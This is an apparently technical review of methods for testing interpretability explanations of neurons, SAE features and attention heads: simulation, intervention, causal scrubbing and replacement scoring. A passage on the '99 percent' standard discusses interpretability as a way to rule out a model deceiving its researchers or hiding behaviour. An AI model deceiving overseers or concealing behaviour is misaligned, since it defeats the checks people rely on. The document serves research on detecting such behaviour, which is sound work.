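The test also requires more of a single neuron than its explanation implies. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every year and 0 on everything else. "Years" is then a perfect explanation, but copying the neuron's activation on 2000 into a prompt containing 2023 replaces a 1 with a 1 and changes nothing. The model could still use the neuron to distinguish years from other words. Testing that would require a source prompt with a word that isn't a year. The researchers' definition allows such words, and they give "college" as an example, but they drew the fillers for their 256 pairs from within each concept.

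### Copying sparse features

Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiment used neurons from one older model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, copied the activations of SAE features instead. They tested subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer "is" or "are" to match the subject. They copied the activations of five features from a sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if it reversed the model's preference and copying from a control sentence, in which only a noun other than the subject had changed, did not.

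On Gemma 2 2B, five features were enough in 64 to 65 percent of cases, while features from randomly chosen sets never worked. On the other models, GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate was zero at first and rose to 9, 32 and 4 percent, respectively, after the researchers excluded a group of misleading features from the candidates. In a related experiment on identifying which person in a sentence receives something, no model exceeded 12.3 percent.

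A few sparse features can therefore sometimes do what no single neuron did in the earlier study. However, Delisle and Tan drew their candidates from the features whose removal did the most damage, then added whichever one raised the success rate most on a separate set of examples. They didn't use explanations to choose features, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have led to the right ones.

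### Writing explanations from effects

If input-based explanations miss a unit's effects, an explainer model could work from the effects directly. Paulo and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 9B, using Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer. For each feature, they gave the explainer ten prompts and the tokens whose probabilities rose most when they amplified the feature at the end of each prompt. The explainer then summarised what the feature promotes, for example "numbers".

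To score these explanations, the researchers let Gemma continue 30 other prompts with and without the amplification, for up to eight tokens. The intervention score measures how much the amplified text raises the probability that a scorer assigns to the explanation $e$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(e \mid \text{text with the feature amplified})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(e \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

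With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that amplification typically doubles the explanation's probability. Amplifying almost any feature strongly enough can make the model produce the same few words every time, which would be easy to describe. The researchers therefore compared features at equal Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved.

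One feature made the model produce words about reputation, although its input-based explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. The feature was active where a word about reputation was likely to come next, and such contexts have little else in common. Its effect is easier to describe than these contexts, because describing them would require explaining how the model predicts that reputation is about to come up.

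At layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of the same features' input-based explanations, so features that were harder to explain by their inputs were, if anything, slightly easier to explain by their effects. Early layers and layer 41, near the end of the model, had low intervention scores throughout and showed little correlation. The comparison doesn't test whether a feature's input-based explanation predicts its effect, because the intervention score comes from a separate explanation written from the effect itself.

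### Testing both kinds on inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did make that comparison. They used three sources of evidence, with GPT-4o mini writing the explanation each time:

- For MaxAct, the usual method, it saw the passages that most strongly activate the unit.
- For VocabProj, it saw the tokens that the unit's direction most directly promotes or suppresses. The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which gives each token a score, or logit. Applying the same step to the unit's direction $d$, as $W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d)$, gives a list of tokens without running the model on any text.
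- For TokenChange, it saw the tokens whose logits changed most, on average, when the researchers set the unit to a high activation on 32 random prompts.

Each explanation then went through two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the explanation passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the unit amplified, and again with each of two random units amplified instead. A judge read the explanation and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

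MaxAct did better than the other two methods on inputs and generally worse on outputs, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. The research lab Transluce had chosen the best of several input-based explanations by simulation score for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but this approach did not close the gap on outputs. Giving the explainer both input-based and output-based evidence, or joining the separate explanations, worked better. On Gemma 2 2B, combined explanations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percent on both tests. Adding output-based evidence therefore improved predictions of when a unit is active as well as what it does.

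The best output scores were about 66 percent for residual-stream features and 45 to 50 percent for feedforward units. If the judge was always right when an explanation fitted and guessed otherwise, the explanations fitted about half of the residual-stream features and 18 to 25 percent of the feedforward units. A feedforward layer makes only a small change to the residual stream, so the effect of any one unit may be hard to recognise in a short text.

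The researchers also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj explanations of 100 features by hand, using only explanations that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two explanations | Share |
|---|---|
| They say much the same | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output-based one names a broader concept | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

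Even when both explanations were good enough to pass, most pairs differed. For one feature, the passages were about political events and milestones, while the promoted tokens were about days, weeks and months.

Output-based evidence can also help activate features that researchers consider dead because no text in their sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used VocabProj and TokenChange to activate 62 percent of the dead residual-stream features they tried and 9 percent of those in feedforward layers. Only 12 percent of the revived features responded to a sentence written from an explanation, while 73 percent responded when one of the tokens these methods listed was simply placed after the marker that opens a text, so the token lists helped more than the explanations.

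These methods work only for effects that a list of tokens can express. A feature that tracks position in a text, for example, might not promote any particular words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe their output test as fairly noisy.

### Effects that appear only under intervention

Amplifying a feature at every token, at a strength it may never reach in ordinary text, shows what the feature can do, but the feature may do something else in normal use. Edits can even work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in a case from Makelov and colleagues that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss.

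Suppose that two numbers describe part of a model's state. The first, $u$, is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but nothing later reads it. The second, $w$, has a strong effect on the verb but is always 0 in ordinary text. Now copy the state along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a singular sentence to a plural one:

$$(-1,\,0) \;+\; \frac{1-(-1)}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}} \;=\; (0,\,1)$$

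The edit sets $w$ to 1, and the verb changes. A researcher might conclude that the model represents number along the diagonal direction, although the model never used $w$ for this before the edit.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model doesn't use a feature when it does. This can happen when the model has two routes to the same answer, because removing a feature on one of them may not change the answer.

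If researchers test an SAE feature by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, the reconstruction error also contributes to the measured effect. They can avoid this by changing only the feature's contribution to the activation vector and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Reading effects from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret a feature from its encoder and decoder weights, without active passages or an explainer. They compare the encoder weights (the feature's reading direction) with the model's token vectors to find which input tokens should switch the feature on. They then pass the decoder weights (its writing direction) through the unembedding, as VocabProj does, to find which output tokens it should promote.

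In layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, for example, one feature promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", and another promotes words for "your" in several languages. Liu and Deng label a feature "semantic" if its top tokens have similar spellings and vectors and a few tokens dominate the list. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models qualify, but the share varies with the thresholds, from 10 to 50 percent for Gemma 2 9B.

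Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, so its features can be matched to input and output tokens separately. In its first layers, many features match input tokens and almost none match output tokens. By the last layer, over half match output tokens and none match input tokens. This may help explain why VocabProj did worse in early layers, where a feature can have an important effect that later layers must process before it favours any particular word.

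To check the predictions, Liu and Deng removed one semantic feature at a time at the point in a text where it was most active, and measured the change in the logit of the token it should promote most. They did the same for a non-semantic feature active in the same place. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features, depending on the layer, and at most 0.13 for the non-semantic ones.

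Some of this difference comes from the experiment's design. If later layers didn't react, removing a feature with activation $z$ and direction $d$ would change a token's logit by roughly $z$ times the match between $d$ and that token. The researchers chose the token for its match with the semantic feature, and the passage for that feature's high activation. They chose a comparison feature with a direction of similar length, but did not control for its activation. A large gap is therefore almost guaranteed near the end of the model. The result from layer 5 of Gemma's 42 is more convincing because the effect had to persist through more than 30 further layers. The median change there was 1.36 for the semantic feature and 0.04 for the comparison feature.

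Other features influence which positions the model attends to. Attention in the next layer compares each position's query with the keys of other positions, and a feature's direction can alter either. Removing features identified from the weights as affecting queries changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparison features did. A phrase about words or topics may not be able to describe this role.

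The weights therefore provide information that active passages do not, and using them takes little compute. It is less clear how much they would add to an input-based explanation. Liu and Deng's removal tests compare features with other features, not with explanations, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured the gain from adding a similar list of tokens.

### The features whose removal does most damage

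Explanations matter most for the units that a model depends on most. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of eight models and compared the 100 features whose removal raised the loss most with 100 random ones. One language model wrote the explanations, and another used them to distinguish passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. The scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns come from SAEs that Delisle and Tan retrained after correcting a problem described below.

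| Model | Most damaging | Random | Most damaging, retrained | Random, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
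| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In the first five models, explanations of the most damaging features were nearly useless. When the two language models swapped roles, these features still scored lower than random features, but by a smaller margin (0.05 to 0.18). The difference was small or inconsistent in the Gemma models, and in Llama the most damaging features were slightly easier to explain.

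The main cause is that language models produce a few extremely large values, known as massive activations, which can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance in a layer along one direction, $v$. An SAE can rebuild $v$ with a single feature, or with several that are only partly aligned with it. In the simplest case, two features have directions $v + e$ and $v - e$, and the $e$ parts cancel when both are active. Removing one feature leaves the other's $e$ part uncancelled, which adds a component along $e$ that was not in the model's original state.

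In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside $v$ reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage. The damage therefore came largely from how the SAE had divided up one direction. Another training run divides that direction differently. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

Delisle and Tan corrected for this by training new SAEs on activations without $v$ and adding $v$ back afterwards. The features whose removal did the most damage then scored between 0.72 and 0.77 in every model. In the five affected models, they scored only 0.00 to 0.10 below random features. Having a large effect therefore does not in itself make a feature much harder to explain. But a researcher who ranks an ordinary SAE's features by the damage from removing them may select many that have no meaning of their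 own.

### What an input-side explanation is for

Defenders of automated interpretability can reply that an explanation like "days of the week" is meant only to describe when a unit is active. Huang and colleagues' framework supports this reply, since it treats accuracy about activations and influence on the output as separate claims with separate tests. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly hold that a description needs to predict activations on new passages, including difficult negative examples, while a claim about a unit's role in the model needs a controlled intervention.

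The reply is a fair defence of the explanations, but not of all their uses. Knowing when a unit is active is enough for finding passages about a topic or checking whether a model has recognised something in a text. To steer or edit the model, a person also needs to know what happens when the activation changes, and an input-based explanation provides only a guess about that.

A feature may not be the best tool for steering a model, even when its effect is described correctly. On a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for directions computed directly from the model's activations and 42.3 for directions computed from SAE features, although the two methods used different layers.

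When a unit is replaced with predictions from its explanation, the explanation only has to specify when the unit is active and how strongly. The decoder still holds the unit's direction, so a correct activation produces the correct effect even if nobody can describe that effect.

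## Replacing one component and measuring what is lost

Since a correct activation is enough to produce the correct effect, researchers can test an explanation inside the model. They work out what a component would output if the explanation were true, replace the real output with it, and let the model continue predicting text. They have tried this, or something close to it, on single neurons and single attention heads. Most of the scores are low, and the high ones come from replacements that kept part of the original component.

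### A worked example

Recall that loss recovered is $(L_A - L_R)/(L_A - L_0)$, where $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_A$ the loss with the component ablated and $L_R$ the loss with the stand-in. A score of 1 means that the stand-in is as useful as the original, and 0 means that it is no better than ablation. The score is negative if the stand-in does more damage than ablation. Here are invented losses for a text of three tokens:

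| | Intact model | Component ablated | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Second token | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Third token | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average | 2.000 | 2.200 | 2.033 |

The loss recovered is (2.200 − 2.033)/0.200, or 83 percent, which overstates how well the stand-in replaces the component. On the first two tokens, the stand-in undoes only half of the damage from ablation. On the third, the component was pushing the model towards a wrong word, so ablating it lowers the loss. The stand-in doesn't reproduce this push at all, which raises its score.

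A stricter version counts every change in loss as an error, whichever way it goes:

$$1 - \frac{\sum |L_R - L_0|}{\sum |L_A - L_0|} = 1 - \frac{0.9}{1.4} = 0.36$$

The first formula measures how much of the component's usefulness the replacement preserves, and the second measures how much of the component's behaviour it preserves. Some researchers instead compare the model's full next-token distributions before and after the replacement, using KL divergence or a similar measure. This comparison also counts every change as an error.

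The result also depends on how the stand-in computes activations. A prompted stand-in is a language model that reads the explanation and predicts activations. A fitted stand-in has parameters that researchers adjusted to match recorded data, and a hand-coded one follows rules that a person wrote. Fitting can recover lost performance by using information from the data that the explanation does not contain.

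### Simulated neurons

Bills and colleagues' "ablation scoring" was the first test of this kind for written explanations. It replaces a neuron's activations with those that GPT-4 simulates when prompted with the explanation, adjusted by a scale and an offset calculated from the correlation between simulated and true activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes the score as one minus a ratio, which is how far substituting the simulated activations shifts the model's output distribution, divided by how far substituting the neuron's mean activation shifts it. On randomly chosen text, most explanations scored very close to 0.

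Oikarinen and Weng ran a similar test on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They first measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations by zeroing each neuron in turn and recording how the network's loss and accuracy changed on every image. The 0.2 percent of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5 percent of its total influence, and the top half accounted for 77 percent. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations therefore can't recover much of a neuron's influence.

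Oikarinen and Weng's own explanations are weighted lists of up to ten concepts, such as 2 × "dog" + 1 × "pet" (the weights here are invented). One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Explanations based on top activations had missed the weaker response. To simulate a neuron, they used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image, and took a weighted sum of its estimates for the listed concepts. They chose the concepts and weights to match recorded activations, then adjusted an overall scale and offset to get the best ablation score on separate images. They tested the simulated neuron on a further 10,000 images, using the absolute-loss formula with mean ablation as the baseline.

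| Explanation method | Mean correlation | Mean ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, from image labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted concepts, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The best method undid about 7 percent of the damage. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the shortfall comes from the neurons, which may have no simple explanation, but poor explanations and a poor simulator could also contribute.

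They also found that the ablation score rises roughly with the square of the correlation, and a short calculation suggests why. If a prediction has correlation $r$ with the true activation, the best possible scale and offset leave an error whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that of the activation itself. Mean ablation leaves all of the variation as error. If small errors change the loss in proportion to their size, then

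$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \sqrt{1-r^2} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}$$

For the two weighted-concept methods, this gives 0.044 and 0.074, almost exactly the measured values. It underestimates the other three, perhaps because a few well-explained neurons raise their averages. By the same formula, a score of 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.87, and a score of 0.9 requires 0.995. A correlation that seems high can therefore leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained.

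### The French neuron

Some neurons in language models are active almost exclusively on French text, but that short explanation may leave out much of what they do. In the 2023 written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one of the two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt or Buck Shlegeris, argued that such a neuron might be doing "something inexplicable, but only in cases where the text is in French". A model has several French neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job. Much of each neuron's value to the model may therefore lie in the residual, the difference between its true activation and what "French text" predicts.

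Suppose that a tenth of all tokens are French, and that a neuron's activation is 1 on half of the French tokens, 3 on the other half and 0 everywhere else. The best prediction from the explanation "French text" is 2 on French tokens and 0 elsewhere, which has a correlation of 0.88 with the true activation. But if later layers already get the information that the text is French from other neurons, and use this neuron only to tell the 1s from the 3s, replacing it with the prediction may recover none of the performance lost by removing it.

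Replacing ten such neurons at once makes this worse. They share an explanation, so their replacements all activate together and carry one signal instead of ten.

Nanda, who had helped to study the French neuron, largely agreed. He said that his team had examined it only on EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and hadn't tried very hard to show that it responded only to French. There were several French neurons, and some mattered far more than others. He had offered the neuron as evidence that models have more structure than a random network would, which is a weaker claim than saying that "French" explains the neuron. Nobody in the dialogue reported measuring how much a French stand-in would recover. The sceptics cited Anthropic's results on feature splitting as evidence that the residual is important.

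### Induction heads

The same dialogue discussed attention heads. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from selected earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred. If "Dursley" appeared earlier as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has now reached "Mrs. Durs", the head attends to the token after the earlier "urs" and makes "ley" more likely to come next.

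One of the sceptics first guessed that "they do induction" might explain less than 1 percent of what induction heads do. Another participant asked how much Python code for strict induction would recover, compared with mean ablation, if it replaced the heads. The answer was perhaps 10 to 20 percent, which one participant called "about right based on our causal scrubbing results". This figure is an estimate, since none of them reported running the code.

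Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. It keeps the original component but replaces every input that is irrelevant according to the explanation with the corresponding value from another text. If the explanation is right, the loss should stay the same. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes this test on a small model with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to be especially helpful. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the scores are shares of this 0.053 increase.

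The standard account of induction says where a head gets its three inputs. Its query, which specifies what to look for, comes from the current token. Its keys, which each earlier position offers for matching, come from a head in the first layer that passes along the preceding token. Its values, which it copies, come from the earlier tokens themselves. The researchers tested this account, then allowed more and more information through:

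| What the heads may use | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the first layer's average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads left intact, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

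Each part of the standard account scores fairly well alone, but together they recover 35 percent, close to the product of the three separate scores (36 percent). The later versions recover more because they specify less. The version at 91 percent leaves several heads running as normal, and the researchers were unhappy with how little it specified. A more specific version, with rules about quotation marks, full stops and the word "a", reached 89 percent.

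A coded replacement may score below even 35 percent, because the scrubbed heads still used their own trained weights, and scores were lower on all tokens than on the selected ones. Real heads also do more than match identical tokens. The induction heads in this model seem to respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads in larger models that copy the next token from "concept induction" heads, which copy whole words made of several tokens. Code for strict induction describes only the heads that copy the next token, and ablating those heads stopped models from copying sequences verbatim.

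### A head that suppresses copying

The best result for a single component comes from head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7, counting from zero). *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this head in three steps. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head attends back to the earlier "love", then lowers the probability of predicting it again, which raises the probability of "war".

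The head's weights support this account. For 85 percent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96 percent, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other.

To measure how much the account explains, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the head's output that fits it. At each position, they kept the contributions from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. From each of these they kept only the part that lowers the token's own score, and replaced everything else with its average. Measured by KL divergence relative to mean ablation, this preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the output. In the 1 percent of cases where ablation changed the output most, the figure was 88.1 percent.

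This stand-in is a hand-coded filter rather than an independent replacement. It deletes parts of the head's real output, so the head still determines how strongly to attend to each remaining token. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when, or how much, the head suppresses copying. A module built from their description alone would need this information.

They also tried calculating the attention from the explanation. In the simplest version, the head's attention to an earlier token depended only on how strongly the model was predicting that exact token, and the score fell to 25 percent. It rose to 61 percent when they counted related forms such as "pier" and "Pier" as matches and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers for one head. The dialogue gives the score under a narrower explanation as 30 to 40 percent,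 which matches neither figure in the paper.

The 76.9 percent also depends on the measure. The filter recovered 82 percent when measured by average loss, but only 45 percent when every change in loss counted as an error. Errors partly cancel in the average, as with the third token in the worked example, because this head worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them. *Causal scrubbing*, the appendix to the original write-up of that method, defends averages because some of a model's behaviour is noise, which an explanation shouldn't have to reproduce. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the model performs well, but weaker if the aim is to predict what it will do on a particular text.

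Zero is also too low a baseline for this test. When McDougall and colleagues applied parts of the same filter to other heads in the last three layers, many kept more than half their effect, although copy suppression isn't supposed to describe those heads. The full filter still preserved more of this head's effect than of any other head's.

### What a percentage is worth in training compute

Ablation is a weak baseline when the explanation covers most of a model, because a replacement that restores only basic abilities such as grammar will recover most of the loss. One participant in the 2023 dialogue said that GPT-2 Small is already most of the way from an ablated model to GPT-4 on this scale. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore recover a high percentage of the loss and still leave out everything that makes it more capable than GPT-2 Small.

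The proposed remedy is to ask how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows, so researchers can fit a curve and read off the compute that corresponds to any loss. Suppose that a large model trained with compute $C_0$ has a loss of 2.0, and that models trained with other amounts follow the invented curve

$$L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.1}$$

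Suppose also that ablation reduces the model to guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.8. Then:

| Loss recovered | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3.05 (about that of GPT-2 Small on web text) | 1/82,000 |
| 98% | 2.18 | 1/20 |
| 99% | 2.09 | 1/5 |
| 99.9% | 2.01 | 84% |

Nearly all of the difference between a weak model and a strong one lies in the last few percent of the reduction in loss. The exact fractions depend on the invented curve, but the pattern does not, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

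Equivalent compute has its own weaknesses. The conversion requires a family of models trained in similar ways, and a damaged large model may not resemble a small one with the same loss. For example, the damaged model could still get obscure facts right but make mistakes in grammar. Bushnaq makes the related point in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the same KL divergence probably reflects much more destroyed structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, because a small fraction of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to predict most common tokens roughly right.

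Equivalent compute is less informative for a single neuron or head, since removing the component may barely change the loss. Loss recovered is more useful there, because it divides by the increase in loss from removing that component.

### The argument for 99 percent

Because of the compute argument, the sceptics in the dialogue set a very high standard. One of them suggested, "based on my napkin math", that an explanation of a large model should recover about 99 percent of the loss, relative to a baseline model that uses only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the dialogue, johnswentworth attributes the 99 percent figure to Greenblatt. The speaker also roughly estimated, but wanted to double-check, that recovering less than 98 percent would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

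To rule out that a model is deceiving them, researchers need to explain the abilities that make deception possible, which weaker models probably lack. An explanation that scores 90 percent could cover only harmless abilities. One suggestion was to measure how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation accounts for. The objection was that this only rescales the same number and leaves open how high it has to be.

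One participant objected that 99 percent might be unattainable even for someone who understood everything important, because they expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. The same side argued that GPT-4 is much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places, rather than slightly better on every token, so an explanation that covered those places would be valuable even with a mediocre average. This seems right, but researchers couldn't tell from the average whether an explanation had covered them. They would have to test it on tasks that the weaker model fails. The dialogue's example was a set of interview-level programming problems, of which GPT-4 solved 50 percent and GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent. An explanation that could reach 40 percent would be impressive. The sceptics doubted that this would be any easier than reaching 98 percent on web text,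 since programming also uses a great deal of the model.

Another objection is that any replacement gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, and part of the lost performance may come from this rather than from a wrong explanation. For instance, replacing an output with its mean can change the overall size of the residual stream, which the model rescales before each layer. One of the sceptics disagreed and saw no reason to think that the error came from anything except an explanation that was "importantly wrong".

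*Causal scrubbing* gives some support to the objection. The average of many activations may be a value that never occurs in practice, and the model's response to it can be arbitrary. Ablation can also hide a component's importance. Suppose a model trained with random parts switched off has learned to use module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Zeroing module 2 then does almost no harm, although the model normally depends on it. Replacing module 2's output with its output on another text does much more damage, because the model doesn't switch to module 3.

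GPT-2 Small also compensates for ablated components. When McDougall and colleagues ablated three heads that copy a name to the output, the heads that suppress the copied name had less to suppress, so the model's preference for the name fell by less than the ablated heads had contributed. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of this compensation. If ablation understates what a component does, then $L_A - L_0$ is too small, and the loss added by a given error in the stand-in is a larger share of it.

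One way to reduce the problem is to split the true activation into the explanation's prediction and a residual, keep the prediction, and replace the residual with one from another text. The activation then varies about as much as it normally does, but the residual carries no information about the current text. If the French-neuron argument is right, the loss will still rise. Another idea from the dialogue is to retrain the rest of the model around the replacement, or to fit a linear function on top of it. But retrained layers could also learn to do what the explanation left out, which would make the explanation seem more complete than it is.

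Nobody in the exchange claimed that interpretability had met the standard. Rohin Shah commented that researchers don't reach 99 percent even on pieces of a model's behaviour while keeping their explanations meaningfully sparse. johnswentworth thought 99 percent a sensible everyday standard but didn't want to demand a complete explanation. Showing that a small set of variables determines some part of the model almost exactly would already be progress, even if nobody could yet say what the variables mean.

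How much an explanation must recover depends on its purpose. A partial explanation might be enough to find an unexpected cause of one behaviour, which researchers can then check directly. Ruling out a hidden behaviour is much harder, because the behaviour could be in whatever the explanation leaves out.

### What a sparse dictionary costs before any words

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction damages the model even before written explanations are used to predict the SAE's features. When Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Their test used the features' exact activations, so even explanations that predicted those activations perfectly would have given the same loss.

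If $L_S$ is the loss with the sparse dictionary in place and exact activations, the total damage has two parts:

$$L_R - L_0 = \underbrace{(L_S - L_0)}_{\text{dictionary}} + \underbrace{(L_R - L_S)}_{\text{explanations}}$$

A comparison with the intact model combines the loss added by the transcoder with the loss added by the explanations. To judge the explanations alone, researchers need to compare $L_R$ with $L_S$. EleutherAI's experiments on Pythia found that the transcoder can add little loss when it replaces a single feedforward layer.

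The harm an SAE's error does depends on its direction as well as its size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAEs were losing something especially important to the model's predictions. Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim later argued that random directions made a poor comparison, because models are less sensitive to them than to the directions in which real activations vary. Against a more realistic baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

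Training an SAE only to minimise squared distance ignores how much each error affects the model's predictions. In 2025, Adam Karvonen found that adding a short final stage of training, which also penalised changes in those predictions, removed 20 to 50 percent of the extra loss with little extra compute, leaving at least half of it.

Even a dictionary with no loss might not contain the variables the model computes with. In the comments on the dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a network that draws animals from fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. An SAE trained on its activations might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each animal is a recurring combination of the fifty numbers. Replacing the activations with these features would work well on familiar animals, but the drawing layers compute with the fifty numbers and don't use the concept of a giraffe.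 They could draw a unicorn from suitable numbers even if no unicorn had appeared in training. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that a language model does a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. An SAE has too few features to represent every combination in every task separately, so training pushes it somewhat toward finding the underlying variables instead.

The participants in the dialogue had also suggested testing written explanations directly. Researchers would write the best English explanations they could for randomly chosen SAE components, with as much effort as necessary, and measure how much training compute those explanations were worth.

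## Replacing a layer's encoder with a model that reads the explanations

Two EleutherAI studies come close to that proposal. In both, the researchers kept a sparse dictionary's decoder and replaced its encoder with a language model that reads a feature's explanation and a text, then predicts the feature's activation. In the Gemma 2 9B study, they separately tested the skills such a replacement would need. In the other, Paulo and Belrose carried out the full replacement in one layer of Pythia 160M.

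### Which active features matter in Gemma 2 9B

In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that replacing an SAE's whole encoder with a model that reads the explanations almost completely destroyed the language model's performance. It then split the problem into finding the active features, ruling out the inactive ones and predicting how strongly the active ones activate. The SAE, trained on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, has about 131,000 features, about 50 of which are active at a typical token.

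The researchers tested, without using explanations, how many of those 50 features a simulator would need to find. On 100 sequences of 64 tokens, they kept only some of the active features at each token, with their exact activations. Keeping the strongest 20 percent shifted the model's predictions by the same order of magnitude as using the full SAE, though EleutherAI cautions that the model was probably still much worse. When the researchers picked features at random, they had to keep most of them for a similar result.

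A hypothetical example shows why the strongest features matter so much. Suppose five active features have perpendicular directions and activations of 20, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The squared length of their sum is 400 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1, or 430. A simulator that finds only the strongest feature keeps 93 percent of this total with a sensitivity of 20 percent, while one that misses only that feature keeps 7 percent despite a sensitivity of 80 percent.

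### Finding the active features

Llama 3.1 8B then read 32 tokens of text along with a feature's explanation, and judged whether the feature was active at the last token. For each text, the researchers asked it about every active feature and 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones.

| Simulator | Passages behind the explanations | Sensitivity | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All activation strengths | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
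| Llama 3.1 8B | Strongest only | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Strongest only | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All activation strengths | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also given the detection score | All activation strengths | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also given the fuzzing score | All activation strengths | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

Without the extra scores, the simulators missed more than half of the active features. They did better on strongly active ones, which is why EleutherAI thinks even this sensitivity can sometimes be enough for coherent text. Sensitivity also varied between texts, ranging from 0.28 to 0.54 across the middle half of the texts for the simulator in the first row.

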